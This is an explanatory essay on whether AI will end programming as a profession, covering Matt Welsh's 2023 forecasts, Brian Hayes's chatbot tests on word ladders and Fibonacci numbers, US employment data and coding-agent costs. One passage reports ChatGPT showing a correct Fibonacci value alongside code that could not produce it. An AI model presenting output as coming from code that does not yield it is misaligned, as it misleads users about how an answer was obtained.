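# Will AI end programming as a profession? The debate of 2023 and how it has aged

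## What would it mean for programming to end?

Computer programming is turning an idea into instructions that a computer can carry out. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* puts the number of software developers at 1.7 million in 2025 and their median wage at $135,980, against $50,980 for all occupations. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people in computing have argued about whether AI will take over programming and what would then happen to programmers.

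The computer scientist Matt Welsh, who had worked at Harvard, Google and Apple, published "The End of Programming" in *Communications of the ACM* in January 2023. In *AI and the End of Programming*, published on the website bit-player that September, the science writer Brian Hayes (2023) tried several chatbots on small programming problems and came away doubtful.

The word "end" in those titles could mean quite different things. People could stop typing code but still have jobs making software, or half the jobs could vanish while the rest stayed much the same. Evidence for one outcome is often weak evidence for another, so it helps to know what the work consists of before asking which part of it might end.

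### What a program is, and what programmers do

A program is a list of instructions exact enough for a machine to follow without judgement. For example, a program that emails library members about overdue books must fetch the list of loans, compare each due date with today's date, skip the books already returned, and send a message for each overdue book that remains. Programmers write these instructions, called code, in languages such as Python or Java, and other programs translate the code into the processor's basic operations. Hayes points out that one stray comma can be enough for the machine to reject a program.

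Welsh (2023) sums up computer science as "translating ideas into programs" in *Large language models and the end of programming*, a set of slides for a talk that May. In the library's case, a good deal of the effort goes into the idea. Somebody has to ask the librarians whether a member with twelve late books should get twelve emails, and what should happen when a book comes back to the wrong branch. Somebody also has to write a specification, which states what the program must do and is separate from the code that does it, and decide how the reminder program will fit with the library's existing systems. Once the code exists, a colleague usually reads it before it joins the shared code, and programmers test it, put it into service, watch it run, and repair it when the email provider changes its rules.

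The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists most of these duties for software developers and adds that writing code is "not their primary responsibility". In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Leland Crane and Paul Soto, economists at the US Federal Reserve, explain that the official task list gives the impression that developers code only a little, while developers' own accounts of their duties describe hands-on coding. They set the official list aside on this point.

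Estimates of how much time developers spend coding vary. ITC.ua (2025), a Ukrainian technology news site, reported a breakdown by the market research firm IDC in which "application development" takes 16% of developers' time. The rest goes to requirements and tests (14%), security (13%), deploying new versions (12%), monitoring, and similar work. Amazon has claimed that developers code for only an hour a day, but it offered no evidence and was advertising an AI product at the time. A survey by Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that developers spend the most time writing code, for both new features and existing software. The IDC and Stack Overflow findings may conflict less than they seem to, since application development is also the largest item in IDC's breakdown, and some security and monitoring work surely involves writing code too.

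How much AI could change the job depends a good deal on the share of the week programmers spend writing code. If that share is 16% and AI does all of it instantly, the same team could produce about 19% more software. If it is half, the team could produce twice as much. AI can also help with tests and documentation, which these figures leave out.

### Language models and coding agents

ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a type of neural network. A neural network is a layered web of connections loosely inspired by the brain, and each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. Developers train the network by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting the weights until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. Hayes compares predicting the next word to forecasting tomorrow's weather with a model of the atmosphere. In 2023 the largest language models had 100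 billion weights or more.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a word. It adds each predicted token to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. The training text includes code from public collections such as GitHub, so a system built to predict language can also write Python.

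On its own, a language model only produces text. A coding agent combines the model with software that carries out the commands it writes, such as opening a file or running a program, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. A coding agent given the library's request could write the reminder program, run it on sample loans, read the error message, change the code and run it again, with little human help.

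GitHub Copilot, which came out in 2021, started as an autocomplete tool that suggested how to finish the line a programmer was typing. Newer tools let people build software by describing it in plain English, according to *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* in Communications of the ACM. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named a relaxed version of this practice "vibe coding". In this version, the user accepts what the AI writes, pastes any error messages back in, and mostly forgets that the code exists.

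### Five claims that people run together

"AI will end programming" can mean any of the following.

(a) People stop writing code by hand. AI systems write it, and people say what they want and check the result as closely as they see fit. The library's reminder program is still made of code that anyone could read.

(b) Trained models replace conventional programs. The library gives a model access to the loan records and an instruction to chase late books politely, and has no reminder program. Some tasks already work only this way. Welsh's example is summarising an article, which language models do every day, though nobody has been able to write explicit instructions for it.

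(c) The same amount of software needs fewer people. If the library's system took ten people to build and maintain, it now takes five.

(d) Total employment falls. Fewer people in the whole economy earn a living by making software.

(e) The occupation disappears. Nobody makes software for a living, either because machines make all of it or because accountants, nurses and librarians make their own as a small part of their jobs.

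In his essay, Welsh predicts that trained models will replace most software (claim b) and that AI will write the simple programs that remain (claim a). Hayes doubted that machines could yet solve interesting computational problems on their own. Even if one of them is right, that would not settle how many programmers there will be.

A made-up firm shows why. Its ten programmers build ten library systems a year. Then coding agents arrive, nobody at the firm types code any more, and each system takes one person half a year to specify, check and repair. The firm halves its price. If thirty libraries now buy a system each year, because small ones can afford it, the firm needs fifteen programmers, so employment has risen by half even though hand-coding has ended. If only fifteen libraries buy, the firm needs seven or eight people, and employment has fallen.

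Whether needing fewer people per system means needing fewer people overall depends on how many more systems customers want when the price drops. Crane and Soto describe the same two possibilities for the economy as a whole, and think large growth in demand is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products. Early figures do not show a collapse in employment. The economist James Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, reports record employment of US software developers after three years of AI use, while Crane and Soto find that a wider group of coding jobs is still growing, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT.

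Something like claim (a) has come true before, in an older sense of "code". The first programmers set up physical circuits or wrote in binary, and later ones wrote in assembly language, which stays close to the machine's own operations. When IBM introduced the language Fortran in 1957, it called the product an "automatic coding system" whose purpose, Hayes recalls, was to let a computer "code problems for itself". Most programmers did eventually stop writing at the level of the machine. Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, argues in the article on vibe coding that each such step made old skills obsolete but increased the number of programmers. His argument is a fair reason not to infer (d) from (a), but a weaker reason to expect the number to grow this time, because a Fortran programmer still had to spell out every step of the calculation, and someone who gives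 a request to a coding agent does not.

Employment can also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. A firm may lay off programmers because its customers have stopped buying or because borrowing has become expensive. Crane and Soto therefore try to separate changes in coding jobs from changes in the industries that employ coders. Anyone who attributes a falling job count to AI has to do something similar.

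### Programmers and software developers

Even a count of jobs can mislead, because US statistics divide the people ordinarily called programmers mainly between two occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* describes computer programmers as writing, modifying and testing code, and turning software developers' designs into instructions a computer can follow. Software developers work out what users need, design the software, and usually write code as well. The Bureau notes that the duties overlap in some businesses.

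Software developers far outnumber computer programmers. Crane and Soto put programmers at 0.29% of US employment in 2022 and developers at 1.37%, nearly five times as many, based on the government's monthly household survey, which asks people about their own jobs. The ratio is larger in figures that rest mainly on employers' reports. These show 121,200 programmers in 2024 and, according to *National Employment Trends* in the government's O*NET occupational database, 1,693,800 developers, or about fourteen for each programmer. For 2025, the household survey found 389,000 programmers and 2.33 million developers either working or looking for work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. Both household figures are higher than the employers', but the gap is far wider for programmers, which suggests that many people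 call themselves programmers when their employers call them something else.

Employment in the two occupations has also moved in opposite directions for most of this century. In 2000 they were about equal in size, with 689,000 full-time programmers in FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and 707,000 full-time developers in the matching series, FRED's *Employed full time* (2020). By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1,714,000 developers. Judging by the programmer series alone, the profession had shrunk by more than a third, but the two occupations combined had grown by about half. Chatbots did not cause the decline in programmers over those years, because ChatGPT was not released until 2022.

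In March 2025, Fortune (2025), following *The Washington Post*, reported that the United States had fewer computer programmers than at any time since 1980, when there were just over 300,000. The count had peaked above 700,000 during the dot-com boom and had since dropped to about half of that. These figures were accurate, but they covered only the small category of computer programmers. The headline left out software developers, whose jobs fell by 0.3% over two years, according to VICE, while programming jobs fell by 27.5%. Weighted by the 2022 shares in the household survey, that is a drop of roughly 5% for the two occupations together.

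The Bureau expects programmer jobs to decline by 6% between 2024 and 2034, partly because companies will automate repetitive work and partly because software developers will take over some of the more skilled tasks. It expects developer jobs to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. Some of that growth may be work that programmers used to do, so a record number of developers does not show that the total amount of programming work has grown by as much.

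Crane and Soto avoid the problem of job titles by grouping occupations by skill. The O*NET database rates how important computer programming is to each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5, and they count as a "coder" anyone in an occupation that scores above 2.76, with software developers added by hand. The group covers ten occupations and made up about 3.7% of US employment in 2022. Someone who moves from a programmer's job to a developer's stays in the group, so a change of title does not look like a lost job. However, this definition of a coder is looser, since programmers and software developers make up fewer than half of the group, and the rest include database administrators, statistical assistants and astronomers.

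## What did Matt Welsh predict in 2023, and on what grounds?

In *The End of Programming*, his essay for Communications of the ACM, Welsh wrote about how people will get computers to do things, and little about jobs. He predicted that AI systems "trained rather than programmed" would replace most software, apart from very specialised applications. Where a task was too small to justify running a huge model, he expected an AI to write a simple program for it.

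Welsh cared more about models replacing programs than about AI writing them. He thought tools like GitHub Copilot were only a start, because training models would replace writing programs altogether. He said he would be amazed if universities still built computer science around data structures, algorithms and programming in 30 years, or even in 10.

### The argument of the essay

Welsh argues mainly by analogy with hardware. He supposes that the pioneers of computing were sure every future computer scientist would need to understand semiconductors, binary arithmetic and processor design. He would bet that 99% of people who write software today have almost no idea how a processor works. In the same way, he expects future computer scientists to struggle with textbook exercises such as Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list.

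The analogy explains why people might stop learning to code, but it is a poor guide to whether they safely can. Programmers can ignore the processor because it carries out their instructions exactly, every time. Welsh calls large models "temperamental, mysterious, adaptive agents" and accepts that people can't prove things about them as they can about programs. Anyone who builds on a model has to keep checking its output, whereas a Python programmer almost never has to check the processor's.

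Welsh also pointed to the speed of progress. OpenAI had announced two versions of its image generator DALL-E 15 months apart, and he found the improvement staggering. Pictures were a doubtful guide to programs, because small errors matter more in a program. A slightly wrong date comparison may email the wrong library members, while a picture with a slightly wrong hand is still usable. But he was right to expect fast progress. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer directing AI agents rewrote Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and added about a million lines of code in 11 days.

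Welsh imagined that, instead of programming, an engineer would start up a model that already held all human knowledge and teach it a task with a few good examples. This relies on few-shot learning, in which the user puts worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its weights. The slides for Welsh's May 2023 talk include a small demonstration, an agent that reports share prices. The developer writes sample questions about Apple and Tesla, along with the steps for answering them. The developer also writes a short Python function that fetches the price from a website, so the demonstration still needed some conventional programming.

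Welsh's forecast rested on the idea that the basic unit of computing would become a large, pre-trained model, instead of a processor that fetches instructions from memory and carries them out. In the talk he put it as "The model is the computer." His diagram has a language model in the middle, with short-term memory, a database for long-term memory, and outside tools attached as "peripherals". Coding agents work in a similar way today, and this may be the part of his forecast that has aged best.

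His evidence that the change was already under way was weaker. He observed that machine-learning papers barely mention code, and that the 75-page paper on the language model GPT-3 has three sentences about the software built for the model. But researchers can depend completely on software that their papers don't mention.

### "Computer science is doomed"

That was the heading on two slides of the talk, in which Welsh was blunter than in the essay. He argued that computer scientists have always assumed that people write, maintain and understand programs, and that people are bad at all three. Fifty years of research on programming languages had not helped, he said, and he illustrated this with a list of languages from Fortran to Rust. The list included Malbolge, which was designed to be almost impossible to use.

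The Bun rewrite is evidence against Welsh on this point. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler, which translates the code for the machine, rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. These automatic checks came from programming language research, and they are more useful when an AI writes a million lines than when a person writes a hundred.

In his talk, Welsh described a future software team with a human product manager, an AI that writes the code, and a human who reviews it. A slide near the end dates the slide rule from 1859 to 1975 and computer science from 1959 to 2030. Welsh put it more mildly in his explanation, saying that computer science would come to resemble electrical engineering, a technical skill that a few specialised occupations need, while most people who build software would talk to an AI. The talk goes further than the essay, because it implies far fewer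 specialists as well as a new way of working. Welsh also had a commercial interest in the forecast. During the talk he advertised Fixie, the company he had co-founded, which sold a platform for building applications on language models.

### The price of an engineer's day

Welsh then worked out what it would cost to replace one software engineer with AI. He started from a typical salary of $220,000 and added $92,000 for benefits, taxes and perks, for a total of $312,000 a year, or $1,200 a day over 260 working days. He assumed that an engineer adds about 100 lines of code a day, that a line takes about 10 tokens, and that GPT-3 cost $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. His slide put the AI's cost for the same work at $0.12 a day.

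At Welsh's own figures of 10 tokens per line and $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, 100 lines cost $0.02, so the figure on the slide is six times too high. It would be right at $0.12 per 1,000 tokens, and Welsh may have changed the price in one place and not the other. Correcting the error strengthens his case, because it makes the AI 60,000 times cheaper than the engineer instead of 10,000 times.

Real projects have cost far more. Sumner puts the cost of the tokens used for the Bun rewrite, up to the moment he merged it, at about $165,000 at list prices. The rewrite added 1,009,272 lines, so it cost about $16 per 100 lines, or about 800 times Welsh's corrected figure. The average token price implied by Sumner's figures is about a tenth of GPT-3's, but the agents used nearly 8,000 times as many tokens per line as Welsh had assumed.

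| | Welsh's inputs (2023) | Bun rewrite (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per line of code | 10 | about 78,000 |
| Average price per million tokens | $20 | about $2.10 |
| Cost per 100 lines | $0.02 | about $16 |

Welsh counted only the tokens in the finished code, but most of the tokens an agent uses are input. It works in rounds, and in each one the model rereads the whole history, including the instructions, the files it has opened, and the result of every command. Suppose the library's agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each round adds 1,000 more. Over 40 rounds, the model reads 980,000 tokens. The finished reminder program might be 50 lines long, which Welsh's method would count as 500 tokens.

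*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having eight models each attempt 500 real problems from GitHub projects four times. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code. Input accounted for most of the cost, even though caching makes it cheaper for a model to read the same text again. In the Bun rewrite, rereading cached text made up 72 billion of roughly 79 billion tokens. The agents there wrote about 680 tokens per added line, because their output also included reviews, commands and code that they later replaced.

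Runs that used more tokens did not reliably produce better work. Bai and colleagues found that runs on the same problem could differ up to 30-fold in tokens, and that agents in the runs that used the most tokens often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Experts' estimates of difficulty did little to predict token use. About 7% of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem in the over-an-hour group. A later experiment, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), found that identical runs differed by a much smaller factor, 1.34, and found no wording of the task that narrowed the difference. A firm can probably forecast the cost of a thousand tasks much more accurately than the cost of one.

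### What the cost per line leaves out

Welsh compared an engineer's whole salary with the cost of writing the code alone. The $1,200 also pays for working out what to build, checking it and keeping it running. The future team he describes still has a product manager and a reviewer, but the $0.12 doesn't include their pay.

Lines of code are also a bad unit for measuring cost, because a longer translation would have looked cheaper per line. Bun had 535,496 lines before the rewrite, not counting comments, and the agents added nearly twice that number to do the same job in another language.

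The saving depends heavily on how long people would have taken to do the same work. At Welsh's 100 lines a day, one engineer would take about 39 years to write a million lines and cost $12 million, roughly 70 times the AI bill. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well could have done the rewrite in about a year. At Welsh's salary, they would have cost $936,000, less than six times the AI bill. The second comparison is more realistic, because translating existing code is much quicker than designing new code. It still leaves out Sumner's own time and the large set of automated tests the Bun team had already built. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model that did the work.

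If agents do each task cheaply, people may give them many more tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of AI a day, about 19 times the daily cost Welsh assumed for an engineer. Few other firms are probably spending at this rate, because OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models and its researchers are not typical. But use is growing quickly at OpenAI, where the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the recent growth in the value of that use. Welsh's calculation replaces the engineer's salary with the cost of AI, but OpenAI is paying both.

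### Has trained behaviour replaced programs?

Developers and their agents are adding code to GitHub, a site where many developers store and share their work, much faster than in 2025. If models were replacing programs, people should by now be adding less. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) counted nearly 1 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and an average of 43.2 million merged pull requests (changes to shared code, submitted for review before merging) a month. By August 2026, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), developers and their agents were making 2.9 billion commits a month, double the figure for April. Each month they were also merging about 130 million pull requests and creating about 24 million new repositories, or project stores. GitHub could not add capacity fast enough, and the site had an outage of nearly eight hours.

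The growth has exceeded even GitHub's expectations. In April, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said the year was on course for 14 billion commits if growth stayed linear, and added that it would not (post quoted in Willison, 2026). At August's rate, a full year would bring about 35 billion.

Commit counts exaggerate the increase, though. Monthly commits rose about 35-fold from the 2025 average, while merged pull requests tripled. Agents commit their work constantly, and the 6,778 commits of the Bun rewrite went in as a single pull request. Agents opened 17 million pull requests in March 2026, according to the podcast AI & I. Tripling in about a year is still very fast, and it is growth in something Welsh expected to fade away.

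Paul Dix, the chief technology officer of the database company InfluxData, suspects that most of the new code belongs to side projects and internal tools that nobody regards as critical. Dix (2026), in *The end of programming*, borrows Welsh's title for a different forecast. He expects people to have more software than ever, and agents to write most of it without anyone reading the code. He agrees with Welsh that people will no longer write most programs, but he does not expect programs themselves to disappear.

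GitHub's numbers don't measure how much work has moved into models. A model that answers a customer's question directly produces no commit, so the work done by models could be growing quickly alongside all the new code. So far, models seem mostly to have taken on jobs that no program did well before, such as summarising articles, while conventional software has kept growing.

*Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) offers a more recent version of Welsh's idea. AI now helps people write software, which then produces a result. Cao argues that people will instead state a goal, and an agent will plan, write whatever code it needs, run it, deliver the result and throw the code away. The argument is based on complexity. If any two parts of a system may or may not interact, ten parts allow 2 to the power of 45 patterns of interaction, or about 35 trillion. Human understanding stays roughly fixed while the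 capacity of models grows with training, so Cao concludes that people should hand the decisions to models.

The number is an upper limit, as Cao acknowledges, and programmers work hard to keep most parts of a system from interacting. It is also too large for any model to handle, so it does not favour models over people. Cao does not claim that agents are ready. In EvoClaw, a benchmark he cites, agents score above 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when each change builds on the last, though the benchmark predates the model behind the Bun rewrite.

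Whether to throw code away seems to depend on how often someone needs it. If a librarian asks once which books nobody has borrowed since 2015, an agent can write ten lines, run them and delete them. But overdue notices go out every night, and a stored program sends them for almost nothing and applies the same rule each time. An agent that worked out the job afresh would use tokens every night and might treat the same member differently from one night to the next. Much of the world's software does repetitive work like this, such as payroll and billing, and cheaper models would not remove the need for consistency.

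*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) sets out a position between Welsh's and Cao's. People would maintain a precise description of what the system means and does, and AI would regenerate the code whenever that description changed. This has a commercial precedent in GeneXus, a tool whose users described their systems and did not read the Cobol or Java it generated. Programs would still exist, but people would treat them much as they now treat the machine instructions a compiler produces. The paper proposes experiments to test the idea, but nobody has shown that it works with language models at scale.

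### What Welsh has said since

By 2025 Welsh was director of AI systems at the software company Palantir and still expected models to replace programs. He told Communications of the ACM that people who see vibe coding as translating English into code are missing the point. When you ask someone to pick up some grapefruit at the shop, he said, you don't give them step-by-step instructions. He predicted that people would instruct computers in the same way and called vibe coding "a step in that direction".

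Welsh's analogy suits buying grapefruit, because the errand happens once and most grapefruit will do. It is much less persuasive for a bank's nightly reconciliation of accounts, where the customer wants the steps fixed in advance and open to inspection afterwards. His forecast that AI would write programs has held up better, though it was too cautious in one respect. In 2023 he expected the programs left for AI to write to be simple, but three years later agents were rewriting software as large as Bun.

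## Why did Brian Hayes and other critics doubt it?

Welsh argued mostly from what he expected language models to become, while Hayes looked at what they could already do. He gave several chatbots a puzzle he knew well, checked every answer, and compared his results with larger studies.

Hayes was surprised to find no careless punctuation errors in ChatGPT's programs. Because small mistakes can break code, he had expected a system built on probabilities to go wrong within a few lines. He credits the attention mechanism, the part of a modern language model that relates each token to earlier ones, which helps the model close a bracket it opened many lines before. The errors he did find were in the answers themselves.

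### Word ladders

The aim of a word ladder is to turn one word into another in as few steps as possible, changing one letter at a time and making an English word at every step. COLD becomes WARM, for example, by way of CORD, CARD and WARD. Lewis Carroll invented the puzzle about 150 years ago, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth analysed it in depth in the 1990s. Hayes chose it because it takes computation but hardly any arithmetic, which language models were known to do badly.

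Hayes began in what he calls oracle mode, asking the model for the answer itself. ChatGPT, then running version 3.5, explained the rules of word ladders well and gave two examples, but both were on the web and could have been in its training text. So Hayes asked for a ladder from MARCH to APRIL. The answer went from MARSH to MARIS and from PARIL to APRIL, changing two letters each time. When he complained, ChatGPT apologized and gave a worse ladder, which included the six-letter "APRCHI".

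Another attempt, a ladder from REACH to GRASP, repeated PARSE and PARKS several times and then jumped from PARES straight to GRASP. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, followed the rules for four steps on the same puzzle and then went from PLAGE to PAGES, a change of four letters. Meta's Llama 2 got from REACH to GRASP by way of SPEECH, SEAT and FEET.

A reader named felipe offered a likely explanation in the comments under the essay. Language models receive text as tokens, so REACH may arrive as one or two units rather than five letters. To tell that REACH and PEACH differ in one place, the model must have learned their spelling indirectly. That would explain how a model could describe the rule correctly and then break it. It also makes word ladders an unusually hard test and a poor guide to how a model will do on problems that don't depend on spelling.

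Researchers still test models on word ladders. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) includes them among more than 100 kinds of automatically generated problems. At the harder settings, OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to work through problems before answering, solved 63.5% of the whole collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model without that extra training, solved 40.3%. Those scores cover everything from algebra to sudoku, so they show the benefit of the extra training, not how well either model solves word ladders. One transcript in *LatentGym* (2026), a test bed in which models play one word per turn, resembles the attempts of 2023. Asked to get from BOAT to WORM, the model found MOAT, then kept going in circles as it looked for the next word. It could have continued with MOST, POST, PORT, PORK and WORK. A single transcript can't show how often this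 happens, and a model that is allowed to run code can avoid the problem by writing a program.

### Asking for a program instead

Hayes calls this second approach code-monkey mode. The user asks the model for a program that finds word ladders, then runs it on an ordinary computer, so the model doesn't have to handle the letters itself.

ChatGPT 3.5 wrote a tidy JavaScript program with helpful comments and showed the ladder from MARCH to APRIL that it would supposedly print, which was the same nonsensical ladder as before. When Hayes ran the program, it printed a different one: MARCH, AARCH, APRCH, APRIH, APRIL. Each step changes one letter, but the three entries between MARCH and APRIL aren't words, because the program had no list of English words to check against.

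Without a word list, the puzzle is trivial. You replace each letter in turn with the one you want and finish in at most five steps. The program instead built every possible chain of letter changes until one reached the target. A five-letter string has 125 one-letter variants (25 other letters in each of five positions), and Hayes puts the number of possibilities for a five-rung ladder at 190 million.

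GPT-4's program used the same strategy but included a word list, which made a real ladder possible. The list held only the ten words of GPT-4's own failed ladder from REACH to GRASP, and the program correctly reported that no ladder existed among them. When Hayes asked for a longer list, GPT-4 declined, saying it had no access to a database of words. Hayes then supplied the 5,757 five-letter words that Knuth had compiled, and the program found REACH, PEACH, PEACE, PLACE, PLANE, PLANS, GLANS, GLASS, GRASS, GRASP, the same ladder that Knuth's own program finds.

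The two programs find ladders differently. Knuth's first turns the word list into a graph, a network that links any two words differing by one letter. A ladder is a path along these links, and a method Edsger Dijkstra devised in the 1950s finds the shortest one. For example, the shortest path from LEASH to RETCH runs through LEACH and REACH. The graph has 14,135 links, and each word has about five on average. The graph also shows immediately when two words have no ladder between them, because they lie in separate connected groups. The largest group has only 4,493 words.

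| | GPT-4's program | Knuth's program |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Load the word list | Load the word list and link all pairs that differ by one letter |
| Extending a ladder from a word | Generate 125 strings and look each one up | Follow the word's links, about five on average |
| REACH to GRASP | Nine steps, after generating 219,180 strings, of which 2,792 are words | The same nine steps, with no invented strings |

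Hayes said that if these were student work, he would fail the programs without a word list, pass GPT-4's, and give top marks only to Knuth's, for its efficiency and elegance. This grading is a little hard on GPT-4 if the program has to solve only one puzzle. A computer can look up 219,180 strings in a moment, while building Knuth's graph by comparing every pair of words would take about 16.6 million comparisons, though there are quicker ways to build it. Knuth's method is more efficient when someone wants many ladders from the same list, because the graph only has to be built once.

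### A right answer from the wrong program

Hayes also asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the 100th Fibonacci number. Each number in this sequence is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). The response gave the correct value, 354224848179261915075, and a short JavaScript program that would supposedly print it. When Hayes ran the program, it printed 354224848179262000000.

The program's logic was correct, but JavaScript's ordinary numbers can't hold the 100th Fibonacci number exactly. They keep 53 binary digits, so they can store every whole number exactly only up to 2 to the power of 53, or about 9 quadrillion. The 100th Fibonacci number is about 2 to the power of 68, and at that size JavaScript can store only multiples of 65,536, so it rounds. A special type of number called BigInt avoids this, but the program didn't use it. Since the program could not have produced the right answer,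 ChatGPT must have got it some other way. The number is widely published, so it was probably in the training text.

This failure is more worrying than a bad word ladder. Anyone can see that APRCHI isn't a word, but here the answer was correct, the code looked correct, and only running the code showed that it didn't produce that answer.

GPT-4 did better because Hayes had switched on Code Interpreter, a feature that let it run some of its own code. Its first program repeatedly multiplied a matrix, a small grid of numbers, by itself to produce Fibonacci numbers. Repeated squaring reaches the 100th power in eight multiplications. The program was correct but for some reason failed to run in Code Interpreter. GPT-4 then tried a formula involving the square root of 5, but dropped it because the computer can't store that root exactly. Finally, it got the right answer by adding the numbers one at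 a time in Python, which handles whole numbers of any size. Hayes was impressed by this persistence and found it very human. Coding agents now work in a similar way on a larger scale.

### How often did generated code work?

Hayes turned to published tests for broader evidence, starting with one of Codex, the OpenAI model behind GitHub Copilot. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 short Python problems, such as adding up the odd numbers in certain positions of a list. Each problem came with an average of 7.7 automatic tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, 46.8% with 10 attempts and 72.3% with 100.

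If Codex had a 28.8% chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would have solved about 97% of them. It solved 47%, so some problems must have been easy for it and others nearly impossible. Chen and colleagues give three examples where the chance of success on a single attempt was 90%, 17% and 0.5%.

A hundred attempts at a problem are useful only if you can tell which one is right. Chen and colleagues tested this with a version of Codex that had extra training on small functions. It solved 37.7% of problems on one attempt. Choosing the attempt that the model rated most probable out of 100 raised the figure to 44.5%, but using the tests to choose raised it to 77.5%.

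Codex did much worse on longer and harder problems. On a separate collection that asked for complete programs, with one attempt per problem, it solved about 4% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition-level ones. Chen and colleagues also tested it on chains of simple instructions, such as making the text lowercase and then removing every third character. Each added instruction cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, Codex would succeed on a task with five instructions between one-sixteenth and one-eightieth as often as on a task with one. They noted that a person who can program two such steps can usually program ten.

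Hayes found much the same in four later studies:

- Federico Cassano and colleagues tested several models in many programming languages, and only two of the success rates on a first attempt were above 50%.
- Alessio Buscemi gave ChatGPT 3.5 40 tasks in 10 languages, 10 times each. Of the 4,000 programs, 1,833 compiled and ran.
- Zhijie Liu and colleagues submitted ChatGPT's solutions to Leetcode, a website of practice problems for job interviews. The site accepted between 31% of them (in C) and 50% (in Python). ChatGPT scored much worse on problems published after September 2021, when its training text ended, which suggests that it had already seen solutions to the older ones.
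- Li Zhong and Zilong Wang checked whether programs could cope with trouble, such as a missing file. Between 30% and 50% of them could not, even when the prompt included an example of how to do it.

The Codex figures were two years old when Hayes cited them. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023), published two months after his essay, lists a later OpenAI model at 47%, 75% and 92% on the same 164 problems. One newer model, built on Meta's Code Llama, solved 69.5% on a single attempt, more than double the 2021 rate. Hayes's summary gives little sense of that trend.

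### Hayes's arguments

The essay makes five arguments against Welsh.

1. AI-written code is too unreliable. Hayes thought the Codex results were encouraging as early research, but called the technology "quite hopeless" as an immediate replacement for code written by hand. That was a reasonable view of a model working alone, without tests. The Codex results themselves suggested that tests and repeated attempts would close much of the gap.

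2. The studies tested only short programs. A model that stumbles over 10 lines will probably have much more trouble with 100 or 1,000. The experiment with strings of instructions supports him, though it covered only one model, long before the Bun rewrite.

3. Models treat the most common answer as the right one. When Hayes searched the web for word-ladder programs, almost all the top results came from sites for job applicants and programming contests, and these used the method that generates 125 variants of each word. Knuth's method was in a book, which such sites heavily outnumber. Simple pass-or-fail tests don't catch the problem either. One of the Codex programs that passed checks whether a number is prime by dividing it by every smaller number from 2 upwards. It is always right, but for a large number you might not live to see the answer.

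4. Models offer no source of new algorithms. Hayes could imagine them remixing existing programs but saw no way for them to invent something "wholly new and better". His experiments couldn't test this, because the best method for word ladders had been in print for 30 years.

5. Writing code is valuable in itself. Hayes is never sure he understands an idea until he has turned it into a program, and he doesn't get that benefit by asking a machine for one. He would keep his code editor even if AI became the better programmer.

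The first two arguments depend on how good the models were at the time, so better models could overturn them. The next two are about how language models work, and Hayes expected those obstacles to be harder to overcome. The last doesn't depend on the models. It is a reason people might not want to stop programming, but an employer paying for software may not care about it.

Hayes was less certain about the future than this list suggests. He expected the models to improve, and mentioned proposals to combine them with systems built for logic, such as Cyc, a huge database of common knowledge that the AI researcher Doug Lenat spent four decades building. He also described the dispute over whether language models understand anything, but he liked neither side's conclusion and did not choose between them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had called the models "stochastic parrots",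 which link words only to other words. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, argued that a network can only predict text very well by learning about the world that produced it.

Hayes did suggest that programming was a good place to look for evidence, because people make allowances for a chatbot and fill in what it leaves out, but a computer doesn't. He thought it should also be easier to tell whether a model has a correct picture of a computer, which people designed and understand, than of the whole universe. He ended "of two minds", saying that AI might take over programming or might fizzle, and that he expected to find out soon.

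### The replies

The most important reply came within a day from Simon Willison, a software developer and co-creator of the web framework Django. He commented under the essay that he had asked ChatGPT, with Code Interpreter switched on, to solve five-letter word ladders "like Donald Knuth would". He had to upload a word list, and ChatGPT's first program ran out of time, but it then found a faster way to build the graph and the program worked.

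Willison's result weakens the third argument considerably. The model could produce Knuth's method but didn't use it by default. However, Willison knew to ask for that method because he had just read an essay explaining why it was better. Someone who had never heard of it would have got the common method, and might not have known it could be improved. Willison drew a similar lesson, writing that these tools are "deceptively difficult to use effectively" and give remarkable results mainly to people who know both the subject and the tools. If so, the tools of 2023 were more useful to expert programmers than to people hoping to do without programmers.

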